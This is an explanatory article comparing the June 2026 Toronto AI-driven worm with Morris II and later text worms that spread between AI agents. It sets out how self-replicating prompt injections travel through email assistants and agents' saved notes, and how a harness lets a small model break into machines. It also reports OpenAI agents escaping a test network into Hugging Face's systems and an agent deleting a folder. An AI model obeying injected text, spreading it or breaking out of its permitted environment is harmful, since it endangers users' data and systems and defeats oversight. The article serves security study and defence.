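# The June 2026 autonomous AI worm compared with Morris II, the 2024 generative-AI worm

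## Computer worms and the terms needed to compare these two

A computer worm is malware (software written to do harm) that copies itself from one computer or account to another. The first worm to cause serious trouble on the internet appeared in 1988, and worms worked in much the same way for decades afterwards. The author chose beforehand how the worm would break in, and the worm tried those methods on whatever machines it could find. Researchers have since used language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to design two new kinds of worm. Morris II, from March 2024, is a message that AI email assistants copy into the mail they write. The worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere made public in June 2026 is a program that breaks into machines and uses a language model to work out how. Both can fairly be called AI worms, but they work differently.

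### How a worm spreads

*The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), a retrospective on the 1988 outbreak, defined a worm as a program that can run independently, consumes its host's resources and can put a full working copy of itself on other machines. A virus is code that inserts itself into another program and can do nothing until someone runs that program. For AI worms, "host" needs a slightly broader meaning than it had in 1989, covering any machine, or in the case of Morris II any email assistant, that a worm has reached or could reach.

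A worm has to find a new host, get in, and start a copy of itself there. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the Toronto worm, calls these steps discovery, exploitation and replication. Each copy repeats the steps, so the attacker needs to infect only the first machine by hand.

The hard part for a worm is getting into a machine, which takes a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an attacker in, such as a factory password left unchanged on a camera. An exploit is the code or action that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is the software maker's fix for one.

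The 1988 worm, usually called the Morris worm after its author, the Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris, carried a handful of exploits. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes them: a flaw in the program that delivered mail, another in a program that answered queries about a machine's users, a routine for guessing passwords, and a way to abuse the trust between machines that accepted each other's logins without a password. Morris had chosen all of these methods before he released the worm on the evening of 2 November. The internet then had just over 60,000 computers. The worm infected thousands of them, all Sun 3 workstations or VAX computers running variants of Berkeley UNIX.

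By the next morning people at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies and begun to take them apart. By about nine that evening, roughly a day after the release, the Berkeley group had posted patches for all the software flaws that the worm used. Reynolds reports that the worm stopped once sites had closed those holes, and that most computers were free of it within 48 to 72 hours. This is the weakness of a fixed repertoire: one captured copy tells the defenders everything they have to repair, on every machine. (Passwords were a partial exception even then. Spafford mentions sites where guessing quickly broke more than half of them, and no patch makes people choose better ones.)

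WannaCry, in 2017, did far more damage with only one way in, a vulnerability in an old Windows protocol for sharing files and other resources over a network. According to TechTarget's reference article *computer worm*, WannaCry began each new infection by searching the network for machines that answered requests in that protocol. It encrypted the data on hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya used the same vulnerability later that year, and Guan and colleagues cite an estimate that it caused over $10 billion in damage worldwide.

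The paper argues that every worm so far has carried a finite list of vulnerabilities to exploit, and that patching them has been enough to interrupt the spread. Patches can do this, but they have to be installed on each machine, and the paper somewhat overestimates how reliably people do that. As it points out, a patch for the vulnerability WannaCry exploited had been available for months before WannaCry struck.

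### Language models and the text they obey

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives, which is called the prompt. If a user requests a letter to a landlord, for example, the model drafts one. On its own, a model can only produce text.

An agent is a language model whose output triggers actions. For example, when someone asks for a dentist's appointment, the agent checks the calendar, fills in the clinic's form and sends a confirmation. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, notes and a sequence of tasks. Because the model cannot open the calendar itself, the harness opens it. The harness also keeps a list of the times the clinic has already turned down and gives the model that list before the next attempt.

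Most people use models that run on the computers of the company that made them, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download so that they can run the model on their own hardware. A small one can run on a laptop with no internet connection. Nobody can restrict how people use a model once it is freely available on the internet, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). The maker may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but whoever runs it can get around that training, and the maker cannot cut off their access.

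A model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to work on as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that the model receives as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a job applicant adds a line in white letters to a CV telling the screening software to recommend him, and it does. This weakness matters more for Morris II than for the Toronto worm.

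A jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot declines to explain how to pick a lock, then explains it when the user claims to be writing a crime novel. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which is defined by who gives the instruction rather than by what the instruction is. Attacks can combine the two, as Morris II does.

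Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching stored documents and giving them to a model as context for its answer. When a customer asks whether she can return a pair of shoes, a shop's chatbot looks up the returns policy and answers from that. An email assistant can similarly fetch earlier messages before it drafts a reply. This creates a risk, because anyone who can email the user can add text to the store the assistant draws from.

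A self-replicating prompt is injected text that makes a model repeat that same text in its output. It works like a chain letter whose reader obeys the instruction to copy it and send it on. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, the paper on Morris II, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) describe an ordinary prompt as a kind of code that makes a model produce data, and a self-replicating prompt as code that makes it produce more code. They compare this with older attacks that turn data into code, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program receives more input than it has room for and ends up running part of it. The 1988 worm that Morris II is named after used a buffer overflow as one of its ways in.

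### The two experiments

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, who between them worked at the Technion in Israel, Cornell Tech in New York and the software company Intuit, posted the first version of their paper on 5 March 2024. They named the worm Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm because Cornell students had written both. It spread as an email whose text, or in one variant whose attached picture, made the recipient's AI assistant reproduce it in further emails. The hosts were virtual machines on the researchers' laptops, running an email application the researchers had written. They explain in their January 2025 revision that they did not test the worm on existing products, to avoid releasing it into the world. The 2025 conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen 2025), has a new subtitle and calls the worm RAGworm.

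The Toronto worm became public on 2 June 2026, when the University of Toronto published *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. Jonas Guan, Tom Blanchard and four colleagues wrote the paper, and Nicolas Papernot, a professor of computer engineering at Toronto, led the team. The worm was a program, an agent that broke into machines on an isolated virtual network of 33 and started copies of itself on them. The machines included Linux and Windows systems and small connected devices (the "internet of things"). The agent made its decisions using an open-weight model from 2025, which the team has chosen not to identify. Guan and colleagues state on their laboratory's website that the worm has never run outside the test network and that they left out details that would help someone build another.

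The language model is the victim and carrier in Morris II but the attacker in the Toronto worm, and most of their other differences follow from this. Morris II is a prompt worm, which means that it consists of text and spreads through the AI applications that read it. It can't reach an office that has no such application. The Toronto worm is an AI-driven worm, which means that a language model makes its attack decisions as it runs. It could attack that office through an unpatched server or a reused password, even if nobody there had ever used AI.

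The two worms also differ in who runs the model. Morris II uses whatever model the victim's email assistant already uses, often one hosted by a company that can add a filter. The Toronto worm runs a downloaded model on machines it has taken over, so no hosting company can filter it.

Morris II does not clearly fit the strict 1989 definition of a worm, because its text does nothing until an assistant's model reads it, which sounds more like a virus. Cohen and colleagues apply a looser test, under which a worm replicates itself, spreads to new hosts and does something harmful with the host's resources. That seems reasonable. Spafford had already argued, against colleagues who preferred to call the 1988 program a virus, that programs should be named for how they spread. The Toronto worm fits even the 1989 definition, including the part about living off its host, because it runs its model using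 the computing power of the machines it infects.

The two worms also differ in what the attacker fixes in advance. With Morris II, the attacker writes the text before sending the first email, much as Morris chose his exploits before releasing his worm. Guan and colleagues call the traditional approach "encoded logic" and their own "generated logic", in which the model examines each target, proposes an attack, and revises it if it fails. They cite Morris II as earlier work on self-replicating prompts and say it left open whether a worm can combine self-replication with reasoning about each new target.

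In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a Toronto professor not directly involved in the study, says older worms could only follow their designer's instructions, but "because this is AI powered, it can learn." Here, learning means that as the worm spreads, the harness updates the information it keeps and shows to the model, such as which attempts have already failed. The researchers did not retrain or alter the model.

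### What autonomy, cost and reach mean here

A worm's autonomy depends on which decisions it makes after its release, such as which host to try, how to get in, and what to do when the first attempt fails. The absence of a human operator is a poor measure of autonomy because every worm, including the 1988 one, spreads without one. Morris II is also "zero-click", meaning that it can cause harm without the recipient opening an attachment or following a link. A worm can have both properties and still make very few decisions itself.

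Cost means what the attacker pays to build and launch the worm, plus the marginal cost, which is what each additional infection costs the attacker once the worm exists. A marginal cost near zero is not new; Guan and colleagues treat it as the economic point of worms in general. Tailoring an attack to its target used to be expensive because it took skilled people and time, so attackers tended to save it for valuable victims. A language model can do the tailoring, but somebody has to pay for the computing power it needs at every step, so the cost of an AI worm depends largely on whose computers run the model.

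Reach covers which hosts a worm can infect, how many it reaches and how fast. The two experiments use different units for its spread. For a prompt worm, the unit is the hop, which is one passage from one mailbox to the next. For the Toronto worm, the unit is the generation. Copies started by the first infected machine are generation one, and copies started by those are generation two. Three hops and three generations are both chains of three copyings, but the consequences for victims differ. In a mailbox, a worm can do what the user has allowed the assistant to do, such as read and send mail. The Toronto team counted a machine as fully compromised only when the worm had administrator control of it.

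## Morris II: a message that copies itself through AI email assistants

The Morris II paper has three versions, and the experiments changed so much between them that a figure from one rarely applies to another. In the first, dated 5 March 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested a text worm on ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini Pro and an image worm on LLaVA, an open model that reads both images and text. The second, dated 30 January 2025, drops the image worm and tests the text worm much more thoroughly, on newer models. The third appeared in the proceedings of CCS 2025, an academic security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery.

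### How the message gets from one mailbox to the next

Suppose the attacker emails Anna, whose assistant saves all her mail in a searchable store. A few days later Ben emails Anna about an invoice, and she has the assistant draft a reply. The assistant searches the store for earlier emails on similar subjects, finds the attacker's message among them, and passes them all to the model as context. The model follows the instructions in the attacker's message, so the draft answers Ben's question but also contains a copy of the attacker's text and some private details from Anna's other emails. Anna sends it and Ben's assistant saves it, which completes one hop. The message can spread again when Ben next writes to someone about a related subject.

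Cohen and colleagues call this spread passive because the arrival of the message does not trigger the next hop. The message stays in the store until a later email causes the assistant to retrieve it. The attacker need not act after the first email and cannot choose where the worm goes next, since the text affects only what the model writes and the email application determines who receives it. The leaked details also differ from hop to hop because each model draws them from a different person's mail.

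In the 2024 version, the assistant answered incoming mail by itself. In the revision, Cohen and colleagues instead describe a user who asks the assistant for a draft and then sends it. They note that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace both offer this drafting feature. They still call the worm zero-click, but the term can mislead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the application must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

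An application needs four properties to be at risk:

- It accepts input from other people, as any email program does.
- It adds what it receives to its store automatically.
- It can exchange messages with other copies of the application.
- It uses what it retrieves from the store to write those messages.

An assistant that summarises mail but never writes any lacks the last property, so an injected message might still mislead its user but could not spread this way. A shop's chatbot that answers from a fixed returns policy lacks the second, because nothing a customer types is added to its data store.

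### The 2024 tests

For the text worm, Cohen and colleagues used 50 emails from one author's academic account, half received and half sent. They put the worm in the store and had the assistant answer each of the 25 received emails. They did this with ten different amounts of context, from 5 stored emails to 50, which made 250 queries.

With 5 to 15 emails of context, Gemini Pro copied the message and leaked private data whenever its context included the message, but the search found the message for only 5 to 10% of incoming emails. With 35 to 50 emails of context, the search found it at least 65% of the time, but the model then followed its instructions in at most 30% of cases. Between those extremes, the worm would spread an estimated once in every two to five emails. ChatGPT 4.0 also followed the instructions every time with little context and less reliably with more. A longer context probably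 has both effects because it leaves more room for the message but also adds other text that competes for the model's attention.

The image worm did not need a store of old mail. Its test assistant sorted each incoming email into spam, reply or forward, and chose the recipients for emails it forwarded. The researchers took a real Cyber Monday advertisement from the drone maker DJI, which the assistant had classified as spam, and altered the attached picture until the model classified the email as one to forward. The spread was active, meaning that the email's arrival triggered the next forward. LLaVA chose the recipients from the senders of eight recent emails, and its choice depended partly on their order. It picked people in the first three positions less than 34% of the time, and people in the last five more than half the time.

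The evidence for the image worm is much more limited than for the text worm. It comes from one advertisement, eight emails and a small model that the researchers ran on their own server. They also prepared the picture with full access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial assistants. They considered it plausible that an attacker would have such access, because the number of models in use was limited and many were open. The revision lists worms in pictures and other non-text inputs as future work.

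### The larger experiment of 2025

For the revision, Cohen and colleagues used the public archive of emails from Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They picked 20 employees at random and took 100 emails from each, 50 sent and 50 received. They put each employee's emails in a separate store and added the worm to it. They built the email application themselves with LangChain, a software library for connecting language models to data and tools, and ran most of the tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model.

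The assistant had three jobs, which were writing a new email from a subject line, expanding a short text written by the employee, and replying to a received email. The researchers ran each job 1,000 times and scored retrieval, replication and payload. Retrieval meant that the search had found the worm. Replication meant that the model had repeated the worm's instructions word for word, so a copy with one altered word counted as a failure even if it would still have worked. Payload meant that the output contained at least one item of private data. The researchers multiplied the three rates to get the combined success rate.

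With 20 emails of context, the combined rate was around 20% for both replies and expanded texts. It was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the search found the worm less often. The authors concluded that the worm would reach a new client about once for every five emails a user sends or receives.

Suppose, for illustration, that the search finds the worm for 25% of the emails a user writes, the model copies it 90% of the time, and it leaks something 90% of the time. About 20% of emails would then both copy the worm and leak something (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.2). The chance that ten emails in a row all fail to do so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which leaves about an 89% chance of at least one onward copy. The worm can also spread without leaking anything, so the 20% figure slightly understates how often it would spread.

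The 89% figure is also correct only if every email carries the same risk, which is unlikely because one user may write about related subjects all day while another never does. If half of all users had a combined rate of 40% and the other half had zero, the average would still be 20%, but the chance that a given user passed the worm on within ten emails would be only about 50%.

A bigger problem is that each mailbox held only about 100 emails, so a context of 20 would have included an email picked at random about 20% of the time. The worm did not do much better than chance in the retrieval tests. The researchers tried five different openings for the message. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it included the worm between 19.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the opening, compared with about 70% by chance. They also compared five embedding models, which turn each email into a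 list of numbers so that a search can find emails with similar content. For a search that returned 60% of the mailbox, they give retrieval rates for four of the five models, ranging from 19.9% to 57.1%, all below the 60% expected by chance.

In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, 20 emails are only 0.2%, so the assistant would rarely retrieve a message with no particular connection to the subject. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary queries never retrieved injected text in 11 standard document collections unless the attacker had specially prepared it for retrieval. The 20% is therefore best read as a result for small mailboxes in which the assistant reads a large share of the mail each time, not as a forecast for an ordinary office.

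### How long the copies last

A prompt worm also has to survive being copied. A language model writes its output afresh each time, so it can change a word or drop a line, and the next model works from the damaged copy. To measure this, Cohen and colleagues passed the worm through the 20 employees in 50 random orders. At each step, the model wrote an email on a subject from that employee's sent mail, and its output became the email the next employee received. This made 1,000 runs in total across the 20 hops.

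More than 90% of the copies were still intact and leaking data up to the 11th hop, whether the context held 10 emails or 100. The rate then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th hop, depending on the amount of context. The paper attributes the decline to randomness in the model's output. Because the scoring required exact copies, some later failures may have been altered messages that still worked.

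These figures leave out retrieval, since the researchers placed the worm in the context at every step. They measure how well the text survives once a model reads it, and they can't be combined with the 20% into a single forecast. In a real mailbox, a message that the search misses stays in the store and may be retrieved with the next email. Poor retrieval would mostly slow the worm down, though a user could delete the message before it is retrieved.

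The worm's success depended heavily on the model. With 10 emails of context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the worm and leaked data around 100% of the time over the 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate had dropped to 64% by the last hop. The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Repeating a passage exactly is an ordinary skill for a language model, so a more capable model could well spread the worm more reliably unless its makers have also trained it to ignore instructions in retrieved text.

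The stolen data was less reliable than the copying. In a separate test, the researchers had the worm collect only email addresses. When the model read 10 emails, 26% of the addresses in its output did not appear in any of them. With 100 emails, the figure was 37%. Gemini 1.5 Flash often made up a plausible company address from a name it had seen in an older thread. A recipient would have no easy way to tell the real addresses from the invented ones.

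### Newer models and real products

All of these models have long been superseded, and nobody appears to have published success rates for Morris II on 2026 models. The closest thing to an independent replication is *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025), in which Marinelli, at the University of Oslo, rebuilt the attack with Falcon3, an open-weight model from December 2024. Marinelli reported that the attack still worked but gave no success rates, so the paper is weak evidence even for the models of its own time.

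The weakness behind the worm still exists. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, said that prompt injection of this kind requires ongoing work rather than a one-time fix. Only a test could show whether a current assistant would copy this particular message.

Morris II had only ever run in the researchers' own test set-up, but some early press coverage made it sound as if it were already spreading. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* described it as a worm that "wriggles through the web". WIRED's *Here Come the AI Worms* more carefully described the demonstration as taking place in a largely controlled environment, and reported that several security experts who had reviewed the work thought developers should take the future risk seriously.

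Cohen and colleagues' code repository for the CCS version lists a demonstration of the complete attack on Gemini Workspace, Google's AI assistant for office software. Their statement that they had not tried the worm on existing applications therefore applies only to the earlier work. The repository's description gives no success rate for the demonstration. The CCS version also claims much faster spread than the earlier versions, with each infected client compromising 20 new ones within one to three days, depending on how many emails people send.

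### Limits and disclosure

The worm's most obvious weakness is that the copied instructions and the leaked data are both visible in the email. Anyone who reads a draft before sending it has a good chance of noticing a block of strange text followed by a list of private details. Cohen and colleagues accepted in 2024 that a human check could stop the worm where an assistant only suggests replies. They objected to relying on one, because users should not have to make up for flaws in a system and because a human check does nothing for an assistant that sends mail by itself. Both objections seem right. No person looked at the emails in the 20-hop test, so the long chains there describe a fully automatic system or an office where people send drafts without reading them. For the revision, Cohen and colleagues also built a detector for outputs that closely repeat their inputs.

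The worm sends stolen data to whoever the victim is writing to, so the attacker sees it only if that person is the attacker or passes it on. Cohen and colleagues state this and give the attacker's aim as embarrassing users by exposing their information to one another, a narrower motive than most data thieves have. The harm could still be serious, for instance if a law firm's assistant sent one client's details to another. Spam and propaganda suit this kind of worm better because they don't need to reach a particular recipient to be effective.

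Before publishing in 2024, the researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Google through the companies' bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, although they believed Morris II did not result from a bug in either company's models. On 30 January 2024, Google classified the findings as intended behaviour. After more emails, Google's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, asked for a meeting to discuss the impact on Gemini and possible mitigations.

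Google declined to comment to WIRED. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the researchers seemed to have found a way to exploit prompt injection through input that had not been checked or filtered. The spokesperson added that the company was working to make its systems more resilient and that developers should make sure they are not working with harmful input. That advice is difficult for makers of email assistants to follow, because the assistants have to read whatever strangers send.

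## Later worms that spread as text between AI agents

The email assistants in the Morris II experiments could only write text, so an attack could only do harm through the contents of an email. Many agents in 2026 also keep notes that they reread each time they start, run commands on their owner's computer and exchange messages with other people's agents. If such an agent follows injected instructions, it can delete a folder or rewrite its own standing instructions.

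Prompt worms have become more dangerous mainly because the applications that read them can do more. The Toronto worm, whose model carries out the attack, belongs to a different line of research, though Guan and colleagues call prompt worms important conceptual precursors to it.

### A worm that stays in the agent

AgentWorm first circulated in March 2026 as ClawWorm, named after the software it attacked, OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a free program for running a personal agent on one's own computer, and it had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. OpenClaw agents can join group chats with other people's agents and install skills, which are add-ons that anyone can publish in a shared marketplace.

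*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single message could infect such an agent. The agent saved the worm's text among the instructions it reads at every start, so it carried out the attacker's chosen action whenever it restarted. It also passed the text on to agents it met in chats. A Morris II message, by contrast, has no effect until a search happens to retrieve it.

The researchers ran several agents on one computer, each with its own settings and connected to the others only by a simulated chat channel. They tested three ways of delivering the text, three harmful actions and five models, with 50 trials of each combination, or 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the text, carried out the action after a restart and passed the text on. The worm had up to three attempts per trial, and 63% of trials succeeded.

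The success rate varied by model, from 84% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Delivery through skills, which are add-ons for agents, succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for a plain chat message and 51% for a link to a web page. An agent that rejects instructions from strangers in a chat may still follow an add-on's set-up steps.

In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still had the worm's text after five restarts, and none detected and removed it. Some agents also spread the worm without doing anything else harmful. Kimi-K2.5 saved the text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the harmful action in only 48%, often because it refused the command. The paper calls such agents asymptomatic carriers, and their owners would have little reason to suspect an infection.

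The revised Morris II experiments ran to 20 hops, although Zhang and colleagues describe earlier self-copying attacks as limited to one. They capped their own chains at five hops. The average length was 4.8 hops for skills and 4.1 for web links, but only 3.0 when each agent had to write the text out again. Morris II had the same problem with copies changing as they spread.

The paper also projects how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents. If each infected agent meets five others per round and 40% of those meetings lead to infection, it infects two more per round. In the projection, about 95% of agents are eventually infected even with the most resistant model, if owners clean up 5% of infected agents per round. The 40% comes from the experiment, but the five meetings and the 5% are assumptions. If each infected agent meets only one other per round and owners clean up half of the infected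 agents per round, the worm dies out in the same projection.

The projection also treats every agent as equally exposed and equally easy to infect. Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often outside the laboratory, because real chats carry a lot of other traffic, people may notice a strange request, and not everyone uses the default settings. AgentWorm is good evidence that unmodified, widely used software can carry this kind of worm, but much weaker evidence of how large an outbreak would be.

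### Crossing from one platform to another

Zhang and colleagues also tried AgentWorm on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program. The original version did not work there, so they adapted it by hand, and the adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. This suggests that the weakness is not limited to OpenClaw, but it doesn't show a worm moving from one program to the other.

In May 2026, Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, demonstrated a worm that spread as text between AI agents. They tested three open-source agent platforms, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. The attack started with one message from an ordinary account. It spread through three hops on each platform, and a separate three-hop chain crossed between platforms without any adaptation. The agents only needed to share a messaging channel.

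After the first message, this worm could spread without any human action. Many agents start up at set intervals to check their notes for unfinished work. An infected agent reread the worm's text during one of these checks and then posted it where other agents would see it. Unlike Morris II, this worm didn't have to wait for a related email.

Zha and Wang reduce the attack to three events in a fixed order. An agent saves text from an untrusted source, later reads it back as its own working material, and then does something risky. Days can pass between the first two events, so someone who checks only the latest message could miss the cause, which is already in the agent's notes. They conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, because what an agent reads can change what it decides to do.

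The worm also moved from an agent that could only handle files and send messages to one that could run any command. The second agent carried out the attacker's instructions because they came from a fellow agent. In an office, the agent that answers public enquiries might have no access to anything valuable but still be able to message one that does.

Zha and Wang's measurements are less thorough than those for AgentWorm. They report that both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time, but they don't say how many runs this covers. Both models were already old by May 2026. Zha and Wang also suggest that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes, but they inferred this from how often agents check their notes and did not measure it.

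### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI has since found self-copying injections that worked on more recent models. It found them with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models and expose their weaknesses. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the injections made agents copy them into outgoing emails, files and chat messages. In one simulated case, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection. The tests used GPT-5.5 and research versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

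All of OpenAI's published examples were simulated, and they show one agent making a copy, not a chain of infections. The company described this type of attack as new, although Morris II appears to be an earlier example. Zha and Wang had also already automated the search for such texts, using language models to write and test them.

Newer models may also be harder to infect. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's attacks and reports a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker usually writes to the model directly, whereas a worm arrives in an email, a file or another agent's message. The improvement may carry over to worms, but that test alone isn't enough to establish that it does.

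*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) found a similar mixture of spread and resistance with a gentler method. Six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one was given an idea to promote. Another agent counted as infected if its own notes clearly argued for the idea by the end. Agents only had to be persuaded and pass the idea on in their own words, not repeat a fixed text, so these "mind viruses" fall outside the strict meaning of a self-replicating prompt.

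The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Enthusiasm for whale welfare did spread among Haiku agents. Beliefs also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", and on this evidence that seems a fair description of prompt worms in general.

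### Can a piece of text be malware?

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the term "prompt injection" no longer adequately describes the attacks it covers. When the term appeared in 2022, it mostly meant tricking a chatbot into a bad answer. By January 2026, some injections could survive between sessions, spread and steal data. The researchers call these attacks promptware, meaning malware that starts with a prompt and works through an application's language model. The team includes the security expert Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, who also worked on Morris II.

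Security specialists call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. The paper gives promptware seven:

- Initial access: the injected text reaches the model.
- Privilege escalation: the text jailbreaks the model.
- Reconnaissance: the model finds out what the application has access to.
- Persistence: the text survives for later use.
- Command and control: the application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
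- Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
- Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data.

An attack can skip stages. Morris II covered five of them, all except reconnaissance and command and control.

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 attacks from February 2023 to January 2026, most of them demonstrations by researchers. Three were AI worms: Morris II; Prompt Infection, which spread between cooperating agents; and AgentHopper, which spread through the shared code that AI coding assistants work on. No attack reached six stages. Two of the three worms reached five, compared with seven of the other 33 attacks.

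Much of the difference between those figures (67% for worms against 21%) comes from the definition of a worm. A worm has to spread, so it always gets credit for lateral movement. Of the eight other attacks with lateral movement in the paper's table, five (63%) also reached five stages, which is about the same share as for the worms. Three worms are too few for a finer comparison.

None of the sample's three attacks from 2023 reached four stages, while seven of 12 did in 2024 and 15 of 21 did in 2025 and January 2026. But the maximum has been five since Morris II in March 2024, so the history is less steady than the word "evolved" implies. The researchers chose prominent cases, so the sample can't show how common such attacks are in general.

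AgentWorm appeared too late to be included in the count. In one of its three test actions, the infected agent fetched new instructions from the attacker (command and control), which none of the three earlier worms had done.

A message can be called malware even though it does nothing by itself, just as a malicious script in a web page is only text until a browser runs it. Brodt and colleagues similarly compare promptware to a malicious script, because it can use whatever permissions the application has. They reject the usual analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, because the damage from SQL injection mostly stays in the database.

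A browser follows a script the same way every time, though, while a model may refuse an instruction or reword it. This makes promptware unreliable, as the gap between 84% and 40% in the AgentWorm tests shows, but it is still malware. A more serious problem is that some of the 36 attacks only got a chatbot to produce a misleading or forbidden answer, which is not enough to call them malware. The word fits much better when the text persists, spreads or makes an agent do damage, so it fits both Morris II and AgentWorm.

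Nobody can judge how dangerous a message is from its text alone. The same message might make a chatbot give an odd reply but cause an agent that can run commands to wipe a disk. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the model and its harness as a single unit to assess.

### Text that takes over a hacking agent

A worm would have features of both prompt worms and AI-driven worms if its injected text took over an agent that could break into other machines. It would consist of text, like Morris II, but a language model would choose its attacks, as in the Toronto worm.

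Some security testers use AI agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a client's systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested whether a malicious server could take over such an agent and turn it against its user by hiding instructions in the data it sent back. All 14 variants of the attack worked, but they only affected agents that connected to the server, and the instructions did not copy themselves from one agent to the next.

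In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test network and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes this as a real intrusion across company boundaries, but neither a prompt injection attack on the agents nor a self-replicating worm.

Zha and Wang's study, in which a text spread to an agent that could run any command, came closest to demonstrating the combination. But that agent used permissions it already had, and the text reached it through an ordinary message. Both their study and the AgentWorm study excluded conventional software exploits from the start.

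None of these sources shows a text that takes over an agent, makes it break into another machine and continues from there. The separate results make such an attack plausible, but their success rates can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different agents under different conditions. If someone demonstrated such a worm, its classification would depend on how it continued on the new machine. If the text needed another AI application there to read it, it would still be a prompt worm, even though it had arrived through a break-in. If the hijacked agent instead started a copy of itself there, the worm would be much closer to the Toronto worm.

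## The June 2026 worm: an AI agent that breaks into machines and copies itself

Guan and colleagues work at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute (an AI research institute in Toronto), the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. They wanted to know whether a small, free model could run a worm that breaks into machines. Many experts had assumed that it could not, according to The Star. The best-known hacking model at the time was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations in April 2026. Outsiders cannot download models like that, which are probably too large to run on most of the machines a worm would reach.

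### Three tasks on every machine

On each machine, the worm has to find a weakness, use it to gain control, and start a copy of itself that attacks other machines. Suppose a copy on an office server detects a printer on the same network. It finds that the printer still accepts the factory password, logs in, works out how to get full control, and starts a copy there. The printer isn't powerful enough to run a language model, so the new copy relies on a model running on a more powerful machine. The next machine might have an out-of-date program instead, which requires a different attack.

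A small model can't do all this unaided, because it loses track of long tasks, repeats attacks that have already failed and makes mistakes in routine commands. The researchers therefore built a harness that kept notes for the model, gave it one task at a time and did much of the routine work of copying the worm. They concluded that the success of such an attack depends more on the harness than on the model, so testing the model alone would have underestimated the danger.

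A person still has to start the first copy, Papernot stressed in an October interview with the news agency AFP (eNCA, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, 2026). After that, the worm in the main experiments ran without human help.

### The test network

The worm ran on 33 virtual machines, simulated computers on a laboratory's servers, which the researchers set up to resemble a company's network. Twenty-five ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four stood in for small connected devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and none had software to detect or block an attack, so the network was much easier to attack than most real ones.

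Some of the weaknesses were documented flaws in particular programs, and others were common mistakes in how someone had built or set up a system. These types of mistake were well known, but no published exploit existed for the particular instance, so the worm had to find it and write its own attack. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, said in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) that the worm's intelligence lay in choosing and ordering attacks on "previously identified vulnerabilities". That describes the attacks on documented flaws well but understates what the worm did with the other weaknesses.

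The researchers did 15 runs, each lasting seven days and beginning with one copy of the worm on one machine. The worm started without a map of the network or a list of its weaknesses. But on at least two machines the researchers supplied an ordinary user's login, and the worm only had to turn that into administrator control.

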